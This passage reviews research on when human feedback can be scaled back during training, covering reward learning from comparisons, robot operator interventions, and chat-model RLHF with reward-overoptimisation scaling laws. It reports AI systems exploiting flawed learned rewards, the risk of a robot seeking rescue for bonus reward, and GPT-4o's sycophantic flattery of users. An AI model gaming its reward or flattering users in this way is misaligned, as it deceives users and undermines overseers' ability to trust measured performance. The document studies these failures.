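The experiments used four tasks: swinging up a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, crossing a small maze to reach food, and driving a car to a goal. The budget was 600 labels, roughly an hour of human work. In the runs with a simulated judge, labelling lasted for the first half of training in the pendulum and landing tasks, the first quarter in the maze, and the first fifth in the driving task. The final agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, so stopping the labels early did little harm in these tasks.

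The result was different when a human judge, one of the authors, labelled the maze and the landing task. The labels again stopped after 100 attempts. The agents soon earned a high reward according to the frozen tree, but their true performance declined gradually from the moment the labels stopped.

The trees show why. In the maze, the area with the highest reward included the food but extended beyond it, so the agent sometimes stopped just short of eating. In the landing task, the tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, so the agent learned to descend fast and crash. Both rewards were roughly right, and their flaws mattered only once the agent was skilled enough to exploit them fully.

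Bewley and Lecue then repeated both runs with the same 600 labels spread over more of the training. Labelling lasted for 300 of 400 attempts in the maze and 190 of 200 in the landing task. The new maze tree gave its top reward only inside the food area, and the new landing tree penalised fast descents. True performance almost matched that of an agent trained on the true reward, and it no longer declined.

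This is the most direct evidence on late withdrawal in this line of work, but it comes from four runs with one person. That person had seen the first pair fail before labelling the second, and may have looked out for the same faults. The second landing run had only ten attempts left after the labels stopped, which is very little time for a decline to appear. The maze is the better test because it had 100 attempts after the freeze and still showed no decline.

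When the labels stopped after the same number of attempts, agents trained with a simulated judge kept performing well, but those trained with a human judge did not. The simulated judge compared the total true reward of each attempt, so even small differences affected its answers. A person watching two landings may not notice that one is slightly too fast until the agent starts crashing. This is a reason to keep people involved until they can see the agent's mistakes.

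### Early, late or evenly spread

Even if labels have to continue for most of the run, it is unclear whether most of them should come early. Bewley and Lecue argue instead for asking for more labels as training goes on, because of how many chances each pair of attempts gets to be compared.

Suppose an agent makes N attempts in total, and after each one the judge labels the same number of pairs, drawn at random from all attempts so far. A pair can come up only once both of its attempts exist. The first two attempts are eligible in nearly every round, while a pair that includes the last attempt is eligible in just one. Late rounds also have many more pairs to choose from, so each pair is less likely to come up. If the later attempt in a pair is number m, the expected number of labels for that pair is proportional to

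1/(m − 1) − 1/N.

With 100 attempts, this is 0.99 for the first two, about 0.01 for a pair whose later attempt is number 50, and 0.0001 for a pair that includes the last attempt. A constant rate of labelling therefore gives the first pair about 95 times as many labels as the middle one and nearly 10,000 times as many as the last. The reward model would learn mostly from comparisons between bad attempts.

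To even this out, Bewley and Lecue collect labels in batches. Each pair in a batch must include at least one attempt made since the previous batch, so every pair is eligible exactly once. They make the size of each batch proportional to the number of newly eligible pairs. If a batch comes after every f attempts, batch b has f²(2b − 1) − f newly eligible pairs, counting both orders of each pair. With 100 attempts, a batch after every ten attempts and 600 labels in total, the first batch has 5 labels and the last has 115. The first tenth of training gets about 1 per cent of the labels and the last tenth gets 19 per cent, almost the reverse of the Atari schedule.

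The argument depends on comparing new attempts with all the old ones. Ibarz and colleagues drew their clips only from the latest 100,000 steps, so the number of possible pairs stayed the same. A constant rate then gives every pair the same chance of being labelled, and a falling rate favours the early pairs. The argument also assumes that all pairs are equally worth labelling, and it leaves out how early labels affect what the agent does next. If a poor first reward model sends the agent in the wrong direction, people will have worse attempts to compare later. Bewley and Lecue used the growing batches in all their online experiments, so their results don't show how a constant or falling rate would have done.

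Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared three schedules in *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tests for learning from comparisons. They trained simulated robots with PEBBLE, an algorithm some of the team had developed, using labels from a simulated judge that never errs. All three schedules used the same total number of labels, but the number of questions per session stayed constant, fell, or rose. The falling schedule started with twice as many questions per session as the constant one, and the rising schedule started with half as many.

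Over ten runs of each, neither the falling nor the rising schedule brought a large gain in most tasks, and Lee and colleagues judged both less effective than the constant one. The density argument predicts an advantage for asking more later when pairs are picked from everything the agent has done so far, as they are in PEBBLE. The rising schedule had no such advantage, or one too small to matter, although it lacked the rule that each pair must include a recent attempt.

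This result may not generalise far. The Atari schedule starts at about 4.2 times its own average rate, so it is much more front-loaded than the falling schedule in this test. PEBBLE also has the agent explore alone before anyone answers a question, which makes the first clips more varied than those of a random policy and may make a poor start less harmful. Finally, the judge's labels are perfect, so the test leaves out one reason to ask people later on, which is to let them correct their own earlier mistakes.

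In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) also collect feedback often at first and less often later. They use ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" to train a reward model called R4. They argue that early feedback keeps the reward model's random starting state from steering the agent. The longer gaps later give the agent time to adjust to each new version of the reward model, so that the next clips show new behavior.

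R4 matched or beat four competing methods on six simulated robot tasks. Those methods asked for ratings at a constant rate, so R4's falling schedule might have explained its lead. Kharyal and colleagues therefore gave the competitors the same schedule, and they did about as well as before or worse. They also removed both the schedule and the method for choosing clips from R4. In two of three tasks, R4 performed about as well without either, and using both brought only small gains. The falling rate therefore contributed little to R4's success. All these tests used simulated ratings. The people in the study rated a fixed set of clips, so the schedule was not tested with human feedback.

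R4 also changes the rating classes as the agent improves. For a walking robot, the first 40 ratings divide attempts that score between 0 and 30 into three classes, and later ratings put them all in one. The reward model can therefore learn which attempts are less bad early on, when nearly all of them are bad, and the judge doesn't have to keep making these distinctions later.

All the schedules tested here were set in advance and depend on elapsed training time. Lee and colleagues suggest learning the schedule during training instead, but leave this to future work.

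The choice of clips can matter more than the timing. On a four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues found that asking about pairs of clips on which the reward model was uncertain worked better than asking about random pairs. But the same idea made some tasks worse for Christiano and colleagues and brought Ibarz and colleagues no improvement. In *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025), Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues removed timing from the problem by taking a fixed record of past behaviour and looking for the situations most worth labelling with a limited number of labels. The most valuable labels kept the agent on the best route or helped it get back after straying. Early in training, an agent seldom gets far enough along a good route to stray from it, so labels of the second kind may be hard to collect then.

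## Robots whose operators intervene less and less

In preference-based reward learning, people judge behaviour afterwards, but a robot's operator can intervene to prevent a mistake and show the robot what to do instead. As the robot improves, the operator has fewer reasons to intervene, so the intervention rate, the share of steps during which a person is in control, should fall without anyone setting a schedule. Robotics researchers report this rate as a measure of progress, and it is an appealing way to decide when the operator can leave.

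### DAgger: giving up the controls but not the labelling

The simplest way to learn from an expert is to record what she does and train a policy to predict her action in each situation. But the recordings contain only situations the expert gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a policy to play Super Mario Bros. by imitating a planning program. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so the policy never learned what to do when Mario was right in front of one. Mario often got stuck there, and more recordings did not help.

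Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in situations the expert would encounter, and the task has T steps. One mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations, in which the policy may be wrong on every remaining step. There are T chances to make the first mistake, and each can lead to up to T wrong actions, so the expected number of wrong actions can grow with the square of T, up to a limit of T²ε. With ε = 0.0001, this limit is 1 for a task of 100 steps and 100 for a task of 1,000 steps.

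Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), trains the policy on situations that the learner itself gets into. In round i, the expert and the learner share control according to

π_i = β_i·π* + (1 − β_i)·π̂_i,

where π* is the expert, π̂_i is the current learner and β_i is the probability that the expert controls a given step. Whoever is in control, the expert labels every situation with the action she would have taken. The algorithm adds these labels to all the earlier ones and trains the next learner on the whole collection.

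The expert's share of control has to shrink, because otherwise the learner would keep training on situations it reaches only with the expert's help. Specifically, the average of the shares β_1 to β_N must approach zero as the number of rounds N grows. Halving the share every round meets this requirement, but keeping it at 10 per cent does not.

Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost of the best resulting policy is then at most about u·T·ε plus a constant. ε is the error rate in the situations reached during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only linearly with T. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, as when a robot drops a glass, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

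In the Mario experiment, a quick handover worked best. After 20 rounds, Mario travelled an average distance of 3,030, out of about 4,250 for a complete stage, when the expert's share of control had halved each round, and 2,980 when the expert had controlled only the first round. When the share fell by only a tenth per round, Mario learned much more slowly and was still improving at the end. Halving may have done slightly better because the expert's occasional steps could free Mario when he was stuck, which made the data more varied.

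In DAgger, a human expert gives up control of the robot but continues to label the correct actions. In a racing game, the expert drove only the first of 20 training laps but supplied the correct steering for about 1,000 images from every lap. The kart stopped falling off the track after 15 laps. In a later variant, HG-DAgger, a person takes over only when the robot is doing badly, and the robot learns from what the person does then, so the person does less driving and less labelling as the robot improves.

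### A classifier that learned when to step in

Some mistakes are too harmful to allow even once, so a person has to stop them before they happen. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person oversee an agent learning Atari games and intervene to prevent catastrophes. They then trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions about when to intervene, so that it could take over.

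The person's work took four hours. When the catastrophes were simple, the method prevented all of them without affecting what the agent learned. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent failed because of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. An agent that has learned to avoid cliffs rarely meets one again, so its recent experience contains few examples of the danger. Good behaviour is therefore a poor reason to remove the protection, and the person can stop supervising only if the classifier remains in place.

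An operator can easily hand over to the classifier too early if she judges it by how often it matches her decisions. If one action in 1,000 is catastrophic, a classifier that never blocks anything matches her decisions 99.9 per cent of the time. The share of catastrophic actions it blocks is a better test, but measuring this requires many examples. At ten actions per second, she would have to watch for about 14 hours to see 500 catastrophic actions if one in 1,000 is catastrophic, and about 1,400 hours if one in 100,000 is. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would not scale to more challenging environments because of the human labour it would require.

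### HIL-SERL: the operator decides when to do less

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system from the University of California, Berkeley that trains robot arms directly on physical tasks. Training has five steps.

1. The operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. The researchers train a classifier on them, and its verdict becomes the reward. It is usually right more than 95 per cent of the time.
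2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises while the operator watches. She can take over at any step with a 3D mouse, and her action then replaces the robot's.
4. The system stores her corrections twice, once with the demonstrations and once with the robot's own experience. The learning algorithm draws half of every training batch from each store.
5. The operator steps in often at first, and less often as the robot becomes more successful and faster.

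There is no formula for the last step, so the schedule depends on the operator's judgement. Luo and colleagues advise against long takeovers that end in success, because these make the robot's value estimates too high, especially early on, and can make training unstable. In their experience, the robot improves faster if the operator makes specific corrections and otherwise lets it explore.

HIL-SERL's tasks included plugging parts into a computer motherboard, assembling an IKEA shelf and flipping an object in a pan. Most took between one and two and a half hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took six. The trained policies succeeded in every test. Policies that imitated the same amount of human data succeeded in 49.7 per cent of tests on average, with 29 per cent for inserting a memory card and 2 per cent for the timing belt. HIL-SERL's robots were also 1.8 times as fast on average.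 One task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, was too fast for live corrections, so the robot learned it from demonstrations and practice alone.

After the operator stops intervening, her earlier actions still supply at least half of every training batch, and the success classifier still assigns rewards based on examples she collected. HIL-SERL therefore reduces her live control much more than it reduces her influence on learning. The robot can still surpass her because it learns from her actions together with the reward instead of simply copying them.

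### Fewer interventions from round to round

Sirius, a system from the University of Texas at Austin, has an operator watch the robot do its job and take over when necessary, so that the human–robot team always finishes the task. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) started with a policy trained on demonstrations. After each round, they trained a new policy on all the data collected so far.

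Sirius learns by imitation but gives some actions more weight than others. Interventions get half of the total training weight, however small their share of the data. If they are 10 per cent of the data, each counts five times as much as it otherwise would. The 15 robot actions before each takeover get no weight, because the operator was presumably reacting to a mistake and needed about two seconds to do so. The robot also imitates its own remaining actions, so the operator's decision not to intervene works as a weak form of approval.

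Over three rounds, the intervention rate fell in all four tasks: two simulated assembly tasks, inserting gears, and packing coffee pods. It fell further than with an earlier method that did not discount the actions before a takeover.

The operator still corrected the same number of steps in each round, because a round lasted until the corrected steps reached a third of the number in the original demonstrations. The intervention rate fell because the robot worked longer between corrections. If the quota is 3,000 corrected steps, a round lasts 10,000 steps at an intervention rate of 30 per cent and 30,000 steps at 10 per cent. The operator has to watch all of them, so a lower rate means more watching for the same amount of correction.

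*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and its partners, removes the need for an operator to watch each robot constantly. Its failure detector compares the robot's current attempt with every recorded demonstration. If the attempt differs too much from even the closest one, the detector alerts an idle operator, who can serve several robots. The robot then moves back to an earlier point while a person restores the scene, for example by picking up a fallen mug.

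The researchers tested ARMADA on pouring marbles, hanging up a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. They ran three rounds of attempts and retrained the policy after the first two. The intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. However, ARMADA started from a higher rate, because moving the robot back and restoring the scene takes extra human work. The success rate rose by 25.9 per cent on average, more than four times the gain with Sirius.

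With ARMADA, the intervention rate depends on the detector as well as on the robot. In the mug task, the detector raised an alarm in 78 per cent of failed attempts and 18 per cent of successful ones. If 30 of 100 attempts fail, that means about 23 justified alarms and 13 false ones, and if only 10 fail, about 8 justified alarms and 16 false ones. At these error rates, even a perfect robot would trigger about 18 alarms in 100 attempts, and the operator would not be alerted to 22 per cent of failures. Yu and colleagues found that slow but successful attempts can cause false alarms and that subtle early failures can go undetected for some time.

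ARMADA also shows why a falling intervention rate per robot does not necessarily mean less human work. One group of operators serving three robots in different scenes collected more than twice as much intervention data as with one robot in the same time. The researchers counted this as an advantage because the extra corrections helped the policy fold towels in a fourth, unseen scene.

### Software takes over the intervening

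Two systems from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore go further and let software make the corrections. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained a model to estimate how close the robot is to finishing its task, on a scale from 0 to 1. The software steps in when this estimate, V, has not risen fast enough for a while. It measures the risk as

R_t = (1 − V_t) · Σ γ^i · (ε − ΔV_{t−i}),

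where ΔV is the change in V at each recent step, ε is the progress expected per step, and γ is a number below 1 that gives older steps less weight. Suppose ε is 0.02 and the robot makes no progress for ten steps. Ignoring γ, the total shortfall is 0.2. If V is 0.3, the risk is 0.14, but if V is 0.9, it is only 0.02, so a robot that pauses just before finishing is more likely to be left alone.

When the risk is high enough, the software searches a memory of past interventions for a similar situation and picks a good state that the robot reached afterwards. A separate recovery policy then steers the robot towards that state. A person can still take over if this fails.

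In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out that UniIntervene learns how to intervene before the robot starts training and then stays the same, although the robot needs different help as it improves. Their version learns during the robot's training which of three controllers to use: the robot's own policy, a controller that steers back to a demonstrated path, or a program with a plan for the task. Each use of assistance incurs a small penalty, which discourages assistance when the robot would do as well alone.

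Failure-aware RL predicts failures and learns to recover from them, and AutoSERL corrects the robot using a single demonstration. Both teams used the same model of robot arm and compared their system with HIL-SERL. Each tested five tasks, three of which were common to both: inserting a tube, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. The table shows averages over each team's five tasks, with human control as a share of all training steps.

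| Method | Human control, UniIntervene tests | Success, UniIntervene tests | Human control, UniIntervene++ tests | Success, UniIntervene++ tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 34.3% | 81% | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| Failure-aware RL | 24.6% | 77% | – | – |
| AutoSERL | – | – | 14.3% | 73.7% |
| UniIntervene | 14.6% | 88% | 18.8% | 83.7% |
| UniIntervene++ | – | – | 0.8% | 89.7% |

The reduction in human control is large in both sets of tests, but the evidence for higher success is weaker. In the UniIntervene tests, each method had 20 attempts per task, or 100 in total, so the gap between 88 and 81 per cent is only seven successes and could easily be due to chance.

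UniIntervene++ nearly eliminated human control by having software take over instead. People and software together controlled the robot for 56 per cent of training steps, about as much as people alone did with HIL-SERL. When Lin and colleagues removed the task program and did not let people take its place, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. The human share of 0.8 per cent excludes the work of preparing demonstrations and task programs.

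The software withdrew its help over time, and in one task, moving a ring, this decline reflected the robot's growing skill. The robot's own policy was in control 36 per cent of the time early in training and 91 per cent at the end, while its success rate without help rose from zero to 88 per cent.

### What a falling intervention rate can mean

The intervention rate depends on both how often the robot needs help and how readily the operator gives it. If a robot gets into trouble in 20 of 100 attempts, an alert operator might step in 18 times. If she later tires and notices only half of the problems, she steps in 10 times. The rate has fallen by almost half, although the robot is no better. The rate also falls if she comes to trust the robot and waits longer before taking over. Liu and colleagues treat interventions as a sign of how much the operator trusts the robot, but an operator's trust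 can grow faster than the robot's skill. Their study had only one operator per task, and they acknowledge that this person's skills, familiarity with the system and tolerance for risk may have influenced the results.

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied when people take over from a robot. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks, and the researchers scored every action with a value function from a separately trained expert policy. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its other actions, but its progress over the preceding steps had stalled, so people were reacting to a lack of progress over time rather than to a single bad action.

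A rule based on stalled progress predicted 61 per cent of human interventions, compared with 45 per cent for a rule based on bad actions. But people intervened in only 17.5 per cent of the cases where the stalled-progress rule predicted they would. In most stalls, the person may still be waiting to see whether the robot recovers. People may also be late to correct a robot that makes steady progress towards a bad result.

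People's corrections were often poor too. The human action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, and 30.1 per cent of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. These figures may somewhat understate how well the participants did, because a person who grasps an object from the other side may score worse by the expert policy's standards but still complete the task. Even so, a takeover does not prove that the robot needed one, and a high intervention rate may partly reflect an operator who is making things worse.

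Copying such corrections can make the robot perform worse. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and three universities, describes training humanoid robots with human-like hands, which are harder to control than a simple arm. Even skilled operators hesitated or pulled the robot's hand back when they took over. A policy trained with HG-DAgger to imitate these interventions performed worse on both tasks than it had before the training, and it also often hesitated.

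Q-OIL instead treats a correction as a suggestion of what to try, and adds a bonus to the reward for every step under human control. As interventions become rarer, they make up less of the robot's stored experience, so the bonus loses influence without a separate schedule. If people control 30 per cent of the first 10,000 steps and none after that, human-controlled steps make up 15 per cent of the stored experience after 20,000 steps and 3 per cent after 100,000. This works only if interventions become rarer because the robot is improving. If they become rarer because the operator is tired, the bonus fades too early.

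The bonus could also teach the robot to get into trouble in order to be rescued. To prevent this, Teegavarapu and colleagues keep two value estimates and use the one without the bonus to judge what happens after each step. The bonus then makes the corrective action look better, but not the situation that led to it.

On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 50 per cent of attempts, with people in control for 18.1 per cent of training. A version without the bonus never succeeded, with people in control for 25.2 per cent of training. When pouring coffee beans, Q-OIL succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts with 10.7 per cent human control, and the version without the bonus succeeded in three of ten attempts with 23.8 per cent. Within each task, the version with less human control succeeded more often, but the version without the bonus had similar intervention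 rates in both tasks and different success rates.

The intervention rate can vary widely even for the same method and task. In the two sets of tests from Nanyang, robots trained with HIL-SERL wiped a whiteboard successfully in 85 per cent of attempts, but people had controlled the robot for 30.5 per cent of training in one set and 63.1 per cent in the other. Differences in the operators, the set-up or the length of training could explain the gap. A rule such as "stop supervising below 10 per cent" would therefore mean something different in each laboratory.

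Leaving the robot alone to see what it can do is more informative. Sirius's developers tested each new policy without human help, and UniIntervene++ builds such tests into training. From time to time, its software has to let the robot's own policy act for a set number of steps. The robot passes if it advances far enough along a demonstrated path without straying too far from it. After several passes in a row, the next test is longer, and after a safety problem it is shorter. The software can't help the robot pass, but the robot can fail by taking a different and perhaps better route. Every version that used the software in the experiments also included these tests, so it is unclear how much the tests contributed.

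Tests without help also cover only the conditions in which they take place. In *HACTS*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to open a box, put a bun in a steamer and turn a mug upright. With 100 demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 60 to 80 per cent of attempts when the objects were in familiar places. When the researchers moved the objects to new places, it failed every time. They then replaced half of the demonstrations with 50 corrections that an operator had made in the new places, and success there rose to between 30 and 50 per cent. An intervention rate measured only in the familiar places would not have shown that the robot still needed an operator elsewhere.

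## Chat models that kept collecting human preferences

Developers of chat models mostly did not ask people for fewer comparisons as their models improved, whereas robot operators could step in less as their robots improved. In the two best-documented cases, Anthropic in 2022 and Meta in 2023 collected human comparisons of the newest model's answers about once a week. Meta did cut back on the human-written answers that its models first learned from.

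### Anthropic's weekly updates

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic assistant with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with it and chose between two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply, while in others they tried to provoke the assistant and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic collected the comparisons in three stages.

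| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Best of several replies (usually 16), chosen by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| RLHF models, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

The third stage lasted about five weeks. In each round, the developers gave crowdworkers their best current models, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy on the mixture. They kept several versions in use at once because RLHF makes a model's answers less varied.

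They did this because the reward model had seen few very good answers, so its scores were least reliable for the kind of answer that training produces. To test this, they split the comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a policy against one and scored it with both. The two scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores. This check needs no new labels, but it misses any error that both reward models share.

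Bai and colleagues also tested whether newer comparisons are more useful than older ones. They trained one policy on 44,000 comparisons from the first stage and another on about 15,000 from each of the three stages, with the same settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so it mattered which answers people had judged as well as how many. But the crowdworkers probably became better at the job during the project, which may explain part of the difference.

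Accuracy falls in the table because the replies in each pair became better and harder to tell apart, so the drop doesn't mean that the reward model got worse. A developer who planned to stop collecting labels once accuracy reached 75 per cent would therefore have moved further from that goal as the policy improved.

Bai and colleagues collected almost no harmfulness comparisons after the first stage, although the earlier ones had led to a problem they hadn't solved. Earlier in the project, many policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blame the way they had collected the labels. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful reply, so the model could learn from the data what to avoid but not how to respond well to a harmful request. More labels of the same kind might not have helped, so the developers planned to ask crowdworkers for the best reply in future.

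### Llama 2: more comparisons, fewer written answers

Meta collected far more comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,418,091, in 14 batches that arrived about once a week. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and recorded how much better their choice was. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, and the last four batches contained 55 per cent of the total. The labelling rate therefore rose steeply, whereas it fell in the Atari experiments.

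The developers trained five successive versions of the chat model with RLHF. Before each new version, they collected comparisons of the latest version's answers, because distribution shift can quickly make a reward model less accurate. They also set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing, so their test data stayed current as the model changed.

When collection ended, the reward models were still improving with more data. But the comparisons were getting harder, and in later batches annotators more often rated the two answers as nearly equal. The helpfulness reward model matched annotators' preferences on 80.7 per cent of test pairs in which one answer was significantly better, but on only 54.7 per cent of pairs with a negligible difference, little better than chance.

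Meta did withdraw one kind of human feedback, the human-written answers that the model learned from before RLHF. It stopped collecting these after 27,540 examples. It had checked 180 of them against the model's own answers and found that the model's were often just as good. It then moved more of the annotation effort to preference comparisons.

This withdrawal depended on the model's competence at writing, which the developers had measured directly, though on a small sample. Touvron and colleagues argue that a model trained to imitate annotators can't write better than the best of them and also picks up the habits of the worst. But people can still choose the better of two answers when they couldn't have written either, so the same finding would not have justified ending the comparisons.

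The developers also found that discarding old material was risky. They trained the third version only on the best answers sampled from the second, and it became worse at writing rhymes. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions solved the problem.

### Llama 3 and later systems

Meta kept collecting human comparisons for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new preference labels. Annotators could now also edit the answer they had chosen, and the edited answer was then ranked above the chosen and rejected ones. People were writing again, but they were improving the model's drafts instead of writing answers from scratch. The latest models generated some of the other training examples.

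The developers trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but used only the latest batches to train the policy. They trained the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

Lambert writes that as of 2026 nobody outside the companies building the newest models knows how much of the preference data behind those models comes from people and how much from AI. No openly released model comes with both its full human preference data and the method used to collect it. According to Lambert, the other main ways people now supply data are writing prompts, which determine the topics a model trains on, and working on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

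### How far one reward model can take a policy

To decide how often to collect new labels, developers need to know how long a reward model stays useful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Over-optimisation means training a model past the point where the true quality of its answers starts to fall, even though the reward model's score keeps rising.

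Measuring true quality with people would have required too many labels, so a large reward model played the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these to train smaller reward models. They then trained policies against the small reward models and scored the results with the large one. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

R is the gain over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from it. The constant α describes how quickly the true score rises at first, and β describes how strongly the gain shrinks as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model learned from. The formula doesn't hold very close to the starting point, where it would imply an infinitely steep rise.

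The peak is where the slope is zero. Written out, R = αd − βd ln d, so the slope is α − β ln d − β. Setting this to zero gives ln d = α/β − 1, and the true score therefore peaks at

d* = exp(α/β − 1).

The gain reaches a maximum of βd*, then falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far from the start as the peak.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. The gain then peaks at 1.8, where d* = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20. If training continues to d = 12.2, the policy is no better than when it started, although its score from the small reward model is much higher. A better reward model that lowers β to 0.3 moves the peak to d = 10.3 and raises the gain there to 3.1.

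In the experiments, larger reward models had a lower β and almost the same α. More labels also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for the number of labels, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out. A developer therefore can't use their formula to work out how many labels she can do without.

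A more capable policy didn't keep the reward model useful for longer. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak scores at almost the same distance from their starting points, though the larger one started with a higher score and gained less. This compares only two sizes, but it doesn't support the idea that a more competent model can learn from a less accurate reward model. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point didn't help either, and had the same effect as stopping earlier.

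DPO has no separate reward model, but overoptimization still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges the answers. A quadratic curve in d fits about as well, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than for this exact formula.

The reward model's score keeps rising both before and after the true score peaks, so finding the peak requires true scores, which in practice have to come from people.

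### New labels in every round

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of new labels. Suppose a developer replaces the reward model at regular intervals, so that the policy covers the total distance d in k rounds of d/k each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Using k reward models instead of one therefore adds βd ln k to the gain. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, a policy trained against a single reward model had lost its whole gain at a distance of d = 12.2. At that distance, the gain is 3.4 with two reward models and 6.8 with four, so the second adds as much as the third and fourth together.

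For k rounds, the peak is at k times d*, so each new reward model lets the policy move another 4.5 units before its true score starts to fall. By this formula, when labels stop, a competent policy can move only as far as a beginner before its true score falls, which is one d* from the last refresh.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated preference collection with small language models and a larger reward model in place of people. In each of four rounds, the larger reward model compared the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a new reward model and ran reinforcement learning again.

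In the first round, the true score collapsed below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence, provided that each round's policy started from the original model. This held even when the reward model was trained on only the latest 1,000 prompts, so the improvement didn't depend on having more labels. That supports Anthropic's finding that newer labels are more useful.

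Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, as it had for rhyming in Llama 2. But the gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four.

The results were much worse when each round continued with the previous round's policy. That policy over-optimised early, and new reward models could not repair it. In the third and fourth rounds, its average true score never rose above zero. In the Atari experiments, by contrast, agents that kept receiving new labels recovered from such drops. One likely reason is that a language model's answers become less varied during long training, leaving it fewer alternatives to learn from.

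Gao and colleagues assume in their calculation that each round continues training the policy from the previous one, which is the setup that failed here. Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps, so stopping each round before the peak might have prevented the failure. Even so, it seems unsafe to pause label collection and count on repairing the damage later.

### Choosing which answers to compare

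A developer can also save labels by choosing better comparisons to label. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) present a Google DeepMind method that updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. They tested it on a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model.

For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers. The reward model has 100 small additional networks, each of which estimates how likely a person is to prefer one answer to another. The method requests feedback on the pair for which these estimates vary most, as Christiano and colleagues did with several separate reward models.

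Suppose three of the networks all give a probability of 0.5 for one pair, but give 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for another. Both averages are 0.5, but the variance is zero for the first pair and about 0.11 for the second, so the method would select the second pair for human comparison. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral."

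With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. At one to ten dollars per comparison, this would save between $180,000 and $1.8 million. The labels for ordinary RLHF were all collected on the starting model's answers, so some of the saving comes from labeling the current model's answers rather than from choosing the pairs well. The paper also extrapolates from fitted curves to project that the method with a million labels would match ordinary RLHF with a billion.

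These experiments simulated human feedback with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human preferences. The same model was also used to judge the final results. Its choices included some randomness, but the simulation left out fatigue and changing standards. Real annotators may also find the most informative pairs harder to judge than average ones, which would reduce the saving.

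The method collects one comparison per prompt throughout, so the labelling rate doesn't fall over time. It chooses only which two answers to show. Asghari and colleagues leave the choice of prompts to future work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

More human feedback can also make a model worse if it weakens the influence of a better signal. This seems to have happened with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI said 500 million people were using each week. After the update, the model became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

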